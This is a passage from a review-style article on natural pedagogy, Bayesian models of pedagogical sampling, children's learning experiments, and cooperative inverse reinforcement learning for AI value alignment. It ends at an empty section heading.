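# Natural pedagogy and pedagogical reasoning in value alignment and human-AI teaching

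## Natural pedagogy: the theory that humans are adapted to teach and be taught

Natural pedagogy is the theory, proposed by developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, that humans are adapted to pass on general knowledge through communication addressed to a learner. It relies on the difference between learning from what one happens to see and learning from what somebody chooses to show. In both cases, the learner has a *prior* belief before seeing the evidence and a *posterior* belief afterward. How far the belief should shift depends on how probable the evidence would have been under each rival hypothesis, and this probability depends on whether the evidence turned up by accident or a helpful person chose it.

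In artificial intelligence, the value alignment problem is how to get a system to pursue what people want when nobody can fully specify what that is. If the system has to learn what people want by observing their actions, it matters whether they are acting for their own purposes or trying to teach it.

### Why watching is not enough

Children see particular objects and events, but most of what they need to learn is general. Theories of learning usually explain this by having the learner generalise statistically from many episodes. Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, drew attention to a quicker route. If someone points at two aeroplanes and tells a child that aeroplanes fly, the child also learns about aeroplanes she has never seen. Such generic knowledge can be taught without words too. When an adult shows a child how to open one milk carton, the child learns how to open others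 of that kind. She does not need to see many cartons because the adult has already picked out what is worth generalising, but she has to trust that the adult knows how cartons work and is willing to help.

They describe their account of how this began as speculation. It starts with hominins who used tools to make other tools. Someone who watches a neighbour shape a stone that is only good for shaping something else can't see what the work is for or which movements matter. Such practices are *cognitively opaque*, meaning that an onlooker cannot find out their purpose or how they work by watching. Observation had been enough for learning simpler skills, but here it would often have failed, putting useful techniques at risk in every new generation. Communication solved this problem. If a skilled person turns to a novice and deliberately shows her the parts that matter, she can adopt them before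 she understands them. Children stood to gain most, since all of their culture's knowledge is new to them.

The evidence for this history is slight. Csibra and Gergely cite an analysis of archaeological data by Tehrani and Riede, who argue that the long stability of craft traditions is hard to explain without some teaching. That would show that our ancestors taught, but not that they had inherited a special capacity for teaching. For that claim, Csibra and Gergely rely on comparisons with other animals and on experiments with infants.

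Some animals teach. Adult meerkats give their pups dead, disabled or intact scorpions depending on how well each pup can handle prey. Animals also communicate, as when bees signal where food is or monkeys warn of an approaching predator. But Csibra and Gergely could find no other species that teaches by communicating something general about a kind of thing. In *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation* (2011), they give this as their first reason for calling natural pedagogy a human adaptation.

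The same point separates them from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human communication to a motive to cooperate with others on shared goals. Csibra and Gergely agree that people communicate to cooperate, but note that they also do so to gossip and to manipulate one another. If people were equipped only to communicate about the present situation, they would have no reason to assume that a demonstration applies to other objects at other times. Experts must also be disposed to demonstrate what is general, and novices to expect it. *Meaning as mentalization* adds that the mechanisms differ. In Csibra and Gergely's account, the two parties find common ground because the learner trusts certain signals, and they don't need a cooperative project to do so. Tomasello's theory therefore implies that an infant who hears an adult call to her should expect something relevant to what they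 are doing together, whereas Csibra and Gergely's implies that she should expect something true of a kind of thing.

### Signals of being addressed

Csibra and Gergely took the idea of ostension from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication, as the philosopher Pierre Jacob notes in *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*. An ostensive signal is a cue, such as eye contact, infant-directed speech or the learner's name, that shows someone is being deliberately addressed. Newborns already respond to such signals. They look longer at a face that makes eye contact than at one that looks away, and they prefer infant-directed speech even when their parents are deaf. In an experiment that Csibra and Gergely describe, Grossmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of four-month-olds while a face on a screen turned its eyes towards or away from them and, a second later, raised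 its eyebrows and smiled. Eye contact and the smile set off the same fast activity over the right front of the brain, but the smile did so only if the face had first looked at the infant.

Hardly anyone disputes that infants are sensitive to these signals, but Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, disputes where the sensitivity comes from and what it is for. She points out that the direct-gaze pictures in the newborn studies had larger dark areas where the irises were, which also made them look more like faces. An inborn preference for faces could therefore explain the result by itself. Newborns also do not show the preference for direct gaze when the head is at an angle, and many four-month-olds in one study looked longer at averted eyes.

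Even if the preference for direct gaze is inborn, other species share it. Heyes lists black iguanas, mouse lemurs and chickens among the animals that react differently to direct and averted gaze, and *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* reports a preference for direct gaze in infant chimpanzees. Her best case concerns a different signal, a prompt response to the infant's actions. Infants enjoy anything that responds to their movements, and Csibra and Gergely argued in 2006 that this helps them find teachers. They reasoned that the wish for such responses could not exist for the sake of attachment, since birds become attached to their mothers without it. Harshaw and colleagues then found that birds have it as well. Newly hatched bobwhite quail are more likely to approach a mother's call if they have heard it in response to their own distress calls, and this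 is enough to make them prefer the call of a different species.

These comparisons make it unlikely that each signal evolved for teaching, but the use of existing signals to teach could still be an adaptation. *Human ostensive signals do not enhance gaze following in chimpanzees* (2018) found that ostensive signals from a human made chimpanzees attend more to objects but, unlike in infants and dogs, did not make them more likely to follow the human's gaze. This may only be because chimpanzees are not domesticated and so read people poorly.

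Researchers also disagree about what goes on in the infant's mind. Heyes reports that Nakao and Andrews (2014) found the theory too lean, because it leaves so much to automatic processes, while Beisert and colleagues found it too rich, because it credits infants with inferences they probably cannot make. Heyes reads it as a theory of function, so even a reflex would fit the theory if natural selection kept that reflex because it made infants teachable.

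### Following the teacher's gaze

An infant who notices that someone is addressing her still has to work out what the person is referring to. Until she understands words, an adult can only show her by pointing at the object, holding it up or looking at it. Csibra and Gergely therefore expect infants to follow a person's gaze when that person has first addressed them.

In *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, Senju and Csibra (2008) tested this by using an eye-tracker to record where six-month-olds looked on a screen. Each infant watched six short videos of a woman at a table with a toy on either side of her. She began by looking down and ended by turning her head towards one of the toys. In between, ten infants saw her look up into the camera for two seconds and raise her eyebrows. Another ten saw a moving cartoon over her head, which drew their eyes to the same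 spot without addressing them. The researchers recorded whether each infant's first glance away from the woman's head went to the toy she was looking at or to the other one. After eye contact, infants looked first at her toy more often than expected by chance (p = .003). After the cartoon, they showed no preference for either toy, although both groups had spent about a second and a half per trial looking at her face. In a second experiment, all twenty infants saw the cartoon and heard a woman say "Hello". They followed the gaze when the greeting had the exaggerated pitch changes of infant-directed speech, but not when it was in a flat adult tone.

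Older infants expect the referent to be a particular kind of object. Gliga and Csibra had an adult look and point behind a barrier while naming a spoon, and 13-month-olds expected to find a spoon there. They did not expect one when a man pointed and a woman's voice said the word.

Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, suspected that eye contact leads infants to follow a person's gaze simply because it attracts their attention. They showed 22 six-month-olds much the same scene with several different lead-ins, including one where the actor looked up at the infant, one where she kept her eyes down and shivered, which attracts attention without addressing anyone, and one where she did nothing before turning. The infants followed her gaze about as reliably after the shiver (p = .027) as after the look (p = .022), but did not follow it when she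 had done nothing first. They also looked at her head for longer in the videos with a look or a shiver (about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.2), as expected if attention explains the gaze following. The cartoon in the earlier experiment, which covered the woman's face and then vanished, may simply have distracted the infants from her. Two of the same researchers later tested 94 six-month-olds, each in only one condition, and again found gaze following with and without any sign of communicative intent.

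So infants do not need an ostensive signal to follow gaze, and the strict form of Csibra and Gergely's claim is false. It is harder to tell whether ostension has any effect beyond drawing attention. The experiment with two tones of voice is more useful here than the one with eye contact, because the infants saw exactly the same pictures in both conditions. Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, repeated it with 22 infants aged five to seven months on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. After a greeting in infant-directed speech, the infants looked longer and more often at the toy the woman was looking at, but after an adult-directed greeting they did not. They had watched her turning head for about the same share of the time in both conditions (69 and 72 per cent), which is evidence against attention as the explanation. However, the infants' first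 glance, Senju and Csibra's main measure, was at chance in both conditions, and the difference between the two tones was significant only in one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction.

*Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy* takes up the same question with a cue that has no social meaning, a flashing square that marked where an object would appear. Before the square appeared, infants saw a face that smiled and talked to them, two puppets talking to each other, or nothing. The puppets are a good control because they are lively and social but don't address the infant. The paper concluded that ostensive signals help infants learn from a new cue, which the shivering experiments could not test because they measured only where infants looked.

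### Learning about kinds

Natural pedagogy's most distinctive claim is that infants assume that what someone shows them holds generally. By 18 months, infants who see an adult react with pleasure or disgust to an object, without addressing them, treat the reaction as that person's taste. If the adult addresses them first, they treat it as a fact about the object and expect other people to react the same way. Toddlers who watch someone hop a toy mouse across a table into a house usually just put the mouse in the house. If the adult first tells them that the mouse lives in the house, they copy the hopping more often, apparently because the hopping is then the only new information in the demonstration.

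*Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants* (Yoon, Johnson and Csibra, 2008) looked for this bias in memory. An object's appearance helps one to recognise others of its kind, but its location does not. The study showed 24 nine-month-olds videos of a woman with an unfamiliar object. In some she greeted the infant and pointed at the object; in others she looked only at the object and reached for it without success. Screens then hid the scene for a few seconds and opened on the same object in the same place, the same object in a new place, or a new object in the old place. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect. They looked longer at a change of object after the greeting and pointing, and longer at a change of place after the reaching. Oddly, the infants seemed to forget the object's location after the pointing, even though pointing picks out an object by its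 location.

Csibra and Gergely used this to reinterpret a well-known infant error. In Jean Piaget's A-not-B task, an adult repeatedly hides a toy in container A and then, in full view, hides it in container B. Infants keep searching in A. The adult usually makes eye contact and talks to the infant throughout, so the infant may take the hiding as a lesson that things like this belong in A. When Topál and colleagues (2008) removed the communicative signals, infants made the error much less often. This result is harder than most to explain if ostension only directs attention. As *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?* explains for the canine version of the task, a signal that only sharpened attention should help the searcher at both hiding places, not send her back to the wrong one.

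The memory experiment has fared worse. Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019), in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, made two preregistered attempts to replicate it. In the first, nine-month-olds looked longer at a change of object whether or not the woman had addressed them. Csibra then told the researchers how their procedure differed from the original, in which the screens had stayed closed for three seconds, not the published five, among other differences. After they corrected these, a second sample showed no memory bias, and the data were about four times as probable if communication had no effect as if it had one. Each attempt used only 24 infants, which may be too few to detect a small effect. To get the second 24, the researchers had to test 79, since most infants fussed or looked away at the wrong moment. The original study had also lost more than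 half of its infants. Small differences in the videos could also have affected the results, though Silverstein and colleagues note that the theory gives no reason to expect this.

Related experiments reproduce different parts of the effect. Okumura and colleagues tested Japanese nine-month-olds with a live adult. With eye contact, the infants noticed when the object changed but not when its location changed. Without it, they noticed both changes. Communication thus seemed to suppress memory for location without affecting memory for the object. By contrast, Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding*, found that eye contact strengthened 36 German infants' response to a changed object but did not affect their response to a changed location. Michel and Thiele (2025), in *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm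 in the Study of Gaze Cues*, review related experiments that measure whether infants recognise an object. In some of these, eye contact helps from about seven months. In one, nine-month-olds did no better with eye contact, infant-directed speech and their own names together than with none of them. It seems safe to say that communication sometimes helps infants remember an object, but not that it reliably shifts their memory from the object's location to its kind.

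Thiele and colleagues raised a second difficulty. They showed another 36 infants two adults who looked at each other and then at the object, but never at the infant. The result was the same as when an adult looked at the infant directly. If watching eye contact between others works as well as receiving it, infants may not need to be addressed themselves, which is supposed to be what triggers the learning.

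The most recent test, on adults, suggests that the benefit of eye contact is also limited to unfamiliar objects. In *The effect of ostensive communication on immediate and delayed memory*, Galusca, Papeo and Bonatti (2025) showed 37 people videos of an actress performing meaningless movements with unfamiliar objects. Those she had looked at reproduced the right movement for the right object 38 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the others, and the advantage lasted a week. With familiar objects such as a key or a stapler, eye contact did not help people remember new movements, and those she had looked at remembered the ordinary movements less well than the others did (48 per cent against 70 when tested immediately). One explanation is that a person demonstrating the ordinary use of a key seems to have nothing to teach. Another is that viewers with nothing to learn from her hands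 spent longer looking at her face, but the experiment did not measure where they looked.

### Teaching across cultures

If natural pedagogy is part of human nature, adults everywhere should practise it, but many anthropologists have denied that they do. Csibra and Gergely quote Joseph Henrich's view that most small-scale societies have "very little active teaching", and Alan Fiske's that children learn most of their culture on their own initiative. They reply that the field reports often contradict the conclusions drawn from them. Whiten and Milner found no teaching in rural Nigeria, but they saw caretakers demonstrating actions to infants and showing them what objects could do. David Lancy concluded that Kpelle parents do not teach directly, but his book describes demonstrations, training and apprenticeship, and quotes an informant as saying, "We will teach our children our work". Such societies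 lack the explaining and justifying common in schools, but Csibra and Gergely think their teaching should be compared with what other animals do, not with Western classrooms.

This is a fair reply to anyone who equates teaching with lessons. But the standard it sets is low, because a society meets it if its adults ever deliberately show a child anything. Much of the Kpelle material also concerns children who are already practising difficult skills and are much older than the children in the theory's experiments.

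Later fieldwork has looked at infants directly. Little, Carver and Legare (2016) found that caregivers on the island of Tanna were less likely than caregivers in the United States to engage an infant face to face when introducing a new object. They suggested that teaching through visible signals may be a Western habit. Hernik and Broesch worked in the same general region of the island, which they chose because it was isolated and little influenced by Western society and formal schooling. They argue that how adults behave is a separate matter from what infants can pick up, and their eye-tracking results suggest that infants there respond to being addressed much as British infants do.

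The Tanna result is compatible with Heyes's alternative account, which she calls cultural pedagogy. On this account, infants inherit a general readiness to bond with people and learn from them, and ordinary learning turns this into receptiveness to teaching as adults treat them as pupils. Telling the two accounts apart would require infants who had almost never encountered communicative signals. The infants on Tanna don't meet this condition, because adults there, including fathers, use infant-directed speech, and the youngest participant was already five months old. Hernik and Broesch also warn that a small amount of exposure to communicative gaze may be enough for learning.

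## How a helpful teacher chooses examples, and what a learner may infer

Csibra and Gergely explain why a learner might trust a demonstration, but not how much it should change her beliefs. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modeled this mathematically in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*.

### Three ways to pick an example

Suppose a child is learning the word "cat" and someone picks out an object for her. In *weak sampling*, that person picks at random from everything in the room and labels the object correctly. It may well be a desk, and then the child learns only that desks aren't cats. Each of the n objects in the room has a 1/n chance of being picked whatever "cat" means, so only the label carries information. In *strong sampling*, the person picks at random from the cats alone, so each cat's chance is one over the number of cats. This lets the learner favour narrow meanings,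 because if "cat" covered every animal in the house, three random examples would probably not all be cats.

In *pedagogical sampling*, the teacher picks examples to lead the learner to the right conclusion, so some true examples are better than others. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching someone what an even number is. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely to be drawn at random, but a learner who saw the first would probably think that "even" means "two".

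### The two equations

Call the idea being taught h and the examples d. The teacher chooses examples according to how strongly they would make the learner believe h:

P(teacher shows d, given h) ∝ P(learner believes h, given d)^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how hard the teacher tries to choose helpful examples. At α = 0, she picks at random among the examples that are true of h. At α = 1, she is twice as likely to pick an example that would leave the learner twice as confident in h. As α grows towards infinity, her choices narrow to the examples that would leave the learner most confident in h.

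The learner applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's choice:

P(learner believes h, given d) = P(teacher shows d, given h) × P(h) / Σ [P(teacher shows d, given h′) × P(h′)]

Here P(h) is the learner's prior belief, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that she is considering.

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random and work out what a learner would conclude from them, then what a teacher would show that learner, then what a learner who expected such a teacher would conclude, and so on until the answers stop changing at a *fixed point*. Shafto and colleagues claim only that two rational people would end up at the fixed point, not that people go through these rounds in their heads. The equations can have several solutions, so the starting point matters. Shafto and colleagues start from strong sampling,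 or from weak sampling if the teacher can also show what the idea does not cover.

For example, a toy might only squeak (h1), or it might squeak and light up (h2). The learner thinks both are equally likely, and the teacher shows her the squeak. Under weak sampling, the learner assumes the teacher tried a random part of the toy and it happened to be the squeaker. This is equally likely under h1 and h2, so her belief in h1 stays at 1/2. Under strong sampling, she assumes the teacher picked at random from the toy's actual functions. The squeak is then certain under h1 but has a probability of only 1/2 under h2, so her belief in h1 rises to 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

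A teacher with α = 1 now chooses an example by considering how this learner would interpret it. If the toy lights up, showing the light would make the learner certain of h2, whereas showing the squeak would leave her only 1/3 confident in it. The teacher therefore shows the squeak with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who knows this and sees the squeak will believe h1 with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5, because the teacher would probably have shown the light if there were one. Further rounds of this reasoning give 6/7, 8/9 and so on towards 1. Belief rises faster with a higher α, and with α = 2 the first round already gives 10/11. With α = 0, belief stays at 2/3.

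The result also depends on what else the teacher could have done. Suppose she could press the spot where a light would be and show that nothing happens. That would be the best way to teach h1, and the squeak would be an equally poor lesson about either toy. Belief in h1 would then stay at 1/2 however many rounds the teacher and learner went through. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) explains why teachers don't usually demonstrate parts that do nothing. Most parts of a toy do nothing, so a working part is more informative, and a helpful teacher will show all the working parts.

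### Teaching games

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in games where people chose examples for a learner or interpreted examples from a teacher, without meeting a partner. In the first game, with 73 undergraduates, a teacher saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points, which the computer labelled as inside or outside it. Labelled points alone can identify the rectangle only if there are six of them in exactly the right places. The model predicts that a teacher can convey the rectangle with two, by putting inside points in opposite corners and outside points close to the edge.

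The 18 people who taught did this. After adjustment for area, 87 per cent of their inside points were in the corners and 97 per cent of their outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle. Learners who thought a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups saw different points.

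The second game avoided this problem. It used "widgets", boxes containing a line whose length varied around an average. Random selection would mostly produce three lines of middling length, whereas a teacher should show a typical line and the two extremes. Of 28 people who chose three widgets to teach with, nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long. Another 84 people saw three widgets and rated whether other lines could belong to the category. Some saw a teacher's selection and others a random one. Regardless of which they saw, some were told that a teacher had chosen the widgets and others that the selection was random. People who believed a teacher had made the selection accepted a narrower range of lines (p < .005), as they should if a teacher would have shown them the extremes.

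In the third game, 86 undergraduates taught or learned how three variables affected one another. The teacher could switch on two variables, one after the other, or the same one twice. For each causal structure, the model's predictions correlated closely with how often teachers chose each of the six possible pairs (r = .94 to .97). Learners found it hardest when the evidence fitted two structures equally well. Suppose the teacher switches on the same variable twice, and both times the other two come on. That variable might cause both of the others (a common cause), or it might cause one that causes the other (a chain). But someone teaching the chain would have switched on the middle variable second, so the learner should infer a common cause.

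In this game, learners who had first played the teacher showed all four effects that the model predicted, but learners who had not taught showed only two. The results of the rectangle game were similar. Shafto and colleagues suggest that reasoning about another person's reasoning is demanding, and that people who have already taught can remember what they would have shown. The model thus describes teachers better than learners who have never taught the same thing.

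### Taught children explore less

If a teacher's silence about other functions is evidence that there are none, a child who has been taught one function of a toy should see less reason to look for others. Bonawitz and colleagues tested this on 85 preschoolers with a toy made of coloured pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a child's reflection in a hidden mirror. In the teaching condition, the experimenter announced, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and made it squeak twice. In a second condition, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third, she pretended to have just found the toy and to have made it squeak by accident. In a fourth, she showed the toy without making it squeak. She then encouraged every child to work out what the toy did, and left them to play.

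A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, compared a direct lesson with one the child saw the experimenter give to another child or to the child's own parent. In a fourth condition, the experimenter said to herself, "I like to make my toy squeak", and made it squeak.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| A lesson on the squeak | 4.00 | 0.72 |
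| The same lesson, interrupted | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An accidental squeak | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| A lesson on the squeak | 3.13 | 0.50 |
| A lesson to another child | 3.94 | 0.75 |
| A lesson to a parent | 5.31 | 1.31 |
| An adult squeaking the toy for pleasure | 5.13 | 1.00 |

In the first experiment, the taught children also stopped playing sooner, after an average of 119 seconds, compared with 133 to 206 seconds in the other conditions. But they had already tried fewer things in the first minute, so their shorter play does not explain the result.

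The model can explain why a lesson to another child had nearly the same effect as a direct one. A good teacher chooses examples to suit what the pupil already knows, and a preschooler can assume that another child knows about as much as she does, but she can't assume this of her parent. Bonawitz and colleagues could not rule out that children also paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although the children learned about the squeak equally well in both cases.

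The children reasoned soundly but reached a wrong conclusion because the experimenter knew about the other three functions and didn't mention them. Discouraging exploration does little harm when a teacher knows and shows everything worth knowing. Otherwise, the learner may miss what the teacher left out or never knew. *Learning from others* (Shafto, Goodman and Frank, 2012) suggests an example from school. Early arithmetic exercises have the form 2 + 1 = 3 but hardly ever 3 = 2 + 1, so children draw sensible but wrong conclusions about what the equals sign means.

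*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, a later experiment with another four-function toy, found that instruction reduced the variety of preschoolers' play only when it came with a demonstration of the function. This fits the model, because a learner can't infer anything from what a teacher left out if the teacher hasn't chosen anything to show.

### Showing and doing

A person who uses an object for her own purposes also gives evidence about it, but weaker evidence than a teacher gives. Shafto, Goodman and Frank imagine a box with two buttons. Bob presses both and a light comes on. Button A might be enough, or button B, or the box might need both. If Bob pressed at random, each explanation has a probability of 1/3. If he knows the box and wants the light on, the probability that it needs both rises to 1/2, because he could have pressed a single button if one had been enough.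 If he is teaching, it rises to 2/3 after one round of reasoning and approaches 1 with further rounds, because a teacher would avoid this confusing demonstration unless both buttons were necessary.

Ho and colleagues applied this distinction to whole sequences of actions. In their model, the demonstrator imagines an observer who assumes she is just doing the task, and she favours sequences from which that observer would correctly infer her goal. This is only one round of the mutual reasoning described above, but it is enough to predict that people will act differently when they are showing a task than when they are just doing it.

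They tested the prediction on 60 people who moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. If the goal was above and to the right, moving right first could look like heading for the goal in the lower right corner, so someone who wanted to be understood should go up first. On the two goals where the model expected a difference, the showing group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. They did this even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

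In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, but each of the other three colours could be safe or carry a two-point penalty. People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it went out of their way to step on safe colours when they could have used white tiles, and sometimes looped back and forth between two safe colours. The teaching model fitted their paths better than a model of ordinary planning, even when that model could behave more randomly, so carelessness alone did not explain the detours.

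### How the model differs from natural pedagogy

Shafto and colleagues say that natural pedagogy and their model of pedagogical sampling concern different parts of Bayes' rule. Natural pedagogy concerns the prior, because a learner who is being addressed expects to hear about a kind of thing. Pedagogical sampling concerns the likelihood, which is the probability that a teacher would have chosen these examples if a given hypothesis were true. For the squeaking toy, natural pedagogy predicts that a child will conclude that other toys like it squeak, and pedagogical sampling predicts that she will conclude that this one doesn't light up. Neither conclusion follows from the other theory alone. Shafto and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary and propose combining them, but did not do so.

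In this model, the learner only has to believe that a knowledgeable, helpful person selected the evidence. The model does not assume an inborn response to ostensive signals or a bias towards generic knowledge. Signals such as eye contact or the sound of her name may give her good reason to believe that the evidence was selected this way, but she can disregard them if she has a better reason to doubt it.

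The preschoolers behaved this way. In the interrupted and accidental demonstrations, the experimenter addressed the child directly, yet the child went on exploring. Children who watched the experimenter teach another child explored less, although nobody had addressed them. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that direct ostensive signals are neither sufficient nor necessary for a child to treat a demonstration as teaching. This counts less against natural pedagogy than it may seem to, because Csibra and Gergely's claims are about infants, and by the age of four a child may have learned from experience that lessons to other children apply to her too. The experimenter had also given the other child the usual signals, which may have helped the onlooker recognise a lesson.

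### When the learner doubts the teacher

If the inference rests on trust in the teacher, a demonstration should rule out less when the learner has reason to distrust the person giving it. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) discusses teachers who commit a "sin of omission", showing one function of a toy and leaving out others, so that the learner reaches a false conclusion from true information. An earlier study had found that six- and seven-year-olds rated such a teacher lower than one who gave the same demonstration with a toy that had only one function. As the model requires, six-year-olds also explored a toy more broadly, after identical demonstrations, if the person showing it had left things out before.

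Younger children find it harder to judge an omission. Gweon and Asaba had children rate a teacher who showed everything and one who did not. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds rated the two differently whichever they saw first, but the 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the fully informative teacher first. Many children apparently can't yet tell when an omission has misled someone, even at the age when the children in the pipe-toy experiments were already drawing conclusions from what a teacher left out.

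Adults also consider why a teacher left something out. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues (2015), in *Not by number alone*, used the model in reverse to estimate α, the teacher's effort, from what he knew and what he showed. In their experiment, 1,024 adults watched one of 15 cartoons about a gadget with four functions and rated a character who demonstrated some or all of them. Viewers gave a teacher who showed two functions a lower rating if he knew all four than if he knew only those two. They also penalised him more for withholding a useful function, such as a weather report, than for withholding a beep. The model, with two parameters fitted to the data, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in average ratings across the cartoons. The viewers were judging somebody else's lesson, so the experiment did not test whether doubts about a teacher change what adults themselves learn.

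### What the model leaves out

The equations assume that teacher and learner agree on the possible hypotheses and on how examples bear on them. When teaching more complex ideas, teachers also rely on how they arrange their examples. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) had 39 people teach rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits". They tended to give a correct string and then alter it slightly to break the rule, writing 12345 and then 1234. Teachers in the rectangle game, by contrast, put outside points near the rectangle's edge but not next to inside points.

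Ouyang and Frank then wrote a program that assumed a helpful teacher had chosen its examples. It usually gave the correct rule a higher probability than a program that assumed weak sampling, in one case 0.8 compared with 0.25. But it had no advantage at α = 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues used throughout. People may choose their examples more selectively than that value implies.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, studied a harder task, in which the learner must find the parts inside a whole. They asked 151 people to teach sets of three motifs, each a pattern of two or three beads, by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all three. For example, if the two colours are written as 0 and 1, the necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain the motifs 000, 11 and 001. The first necklace also fits 13 wrong sets of motifs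 and the second fits 46, so a teacher who thinks about the learner should prefer the first.

Pedagogical sampling fitted people's choices better than strong sampling did. It also correctly predicted that they would favour simple necklaces, because these tend to have fewer misleading interpretations. But people made even simpler necklaces than the model predicted, and they seemed to expect the learner to read from left to right. To teach 00, 100 and 101, they were more likely to string the three together and write 0010010100, whereas the model gave a higher probability to 1000000101. Adding this expectation to pedagogical sampling gave the best fit, and explained people's choices better than a general liking for simplicity did.

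Another 295 people tried to work out the motifs from necklaces made by these teachers, generated by the model or picked at random from the valid necklaces. They identified the most motifs from the human teachers' necklaces and the fewest from the random ones. When they had to make new necklaces, the human teachers' examples still helped, but the model's were not reliably better than random ones.

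The learners found an average of 0.99 motifs, or about one in three. A simulated learner that assumed random selection found slightly more (1.17), and it did better than the human learners with every kind of necklace. Some of the gap may be due to inattention, since people reported motifs that the necklace did not contain in 30 per cent of trials. Even so, the learners could have achieved their scores without thinking about why a teacher would choose a particular necklace. A well-chosen example may help even a learner who doesn't know that someone chose it for her.

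## Teaching a robot what you want

Like a child watching an adult, a robot that learns a person's goals from her behaviour faces the question of whether she is showing it what she wants or just going about her task. The usual method, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. It takes a record of her behaviour and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) under which that behaviour would have been the best choice, or close to it.

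Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two problems with using IRL to align a robot with a person's values. First, a robot that learns someone wants coffee by watching her every morning might try to get coffee for itself instead of for her, though this is easy to fix. Second, efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Someone who wants the robot to make her coffee should show it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do about a pot left on the hotplate, but she would do neither while quickly making herself a cup.

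### A game with one secret

Their alternative is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), also called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants
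- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from. At each step, they both act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot therefore does well only if the human gets what she wants. This gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the human a reason to teach it, although the game doesn't explicitly specify either goal.

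In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, θ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot using IRL can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, a loss of 0.02. But the robot now concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, since anyone with a different θ would have made two of the same thing. It makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

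The same reasoning shows when teaching pays. If she makes one of each, the total is 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Two staples lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. One of each is therefore best when both of these hold:

51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92

51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92

So she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only at 0.5. The robot's best replies stay the same even if it knows she is doing this, so neither player has a reason to change. The robot also learns nearly everything it needs from her choice, because if it knew θ, it would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 0.444 and 0.556. Still, teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of θ.

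Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before leaving it to act alone. When she only collected reward, she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When she chose her route to teach the robot, she visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching routes than after the reward-collecting ones. Teaching worked best when the robot expected her to be fairly reliable but not perfect, because a robot that expects random moves learns nothing from them, and one that expects perfect moves cannot distinguish between reward functions that share the same best route.

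Real teachers help too. Ho and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm learned more from people who were showing how to do a task than from people who were just doing it. In all these cases, the robot benefits from teaching even though its algorithm doesn't assume that anyone is teaching it.

### When the robot expects to be taught

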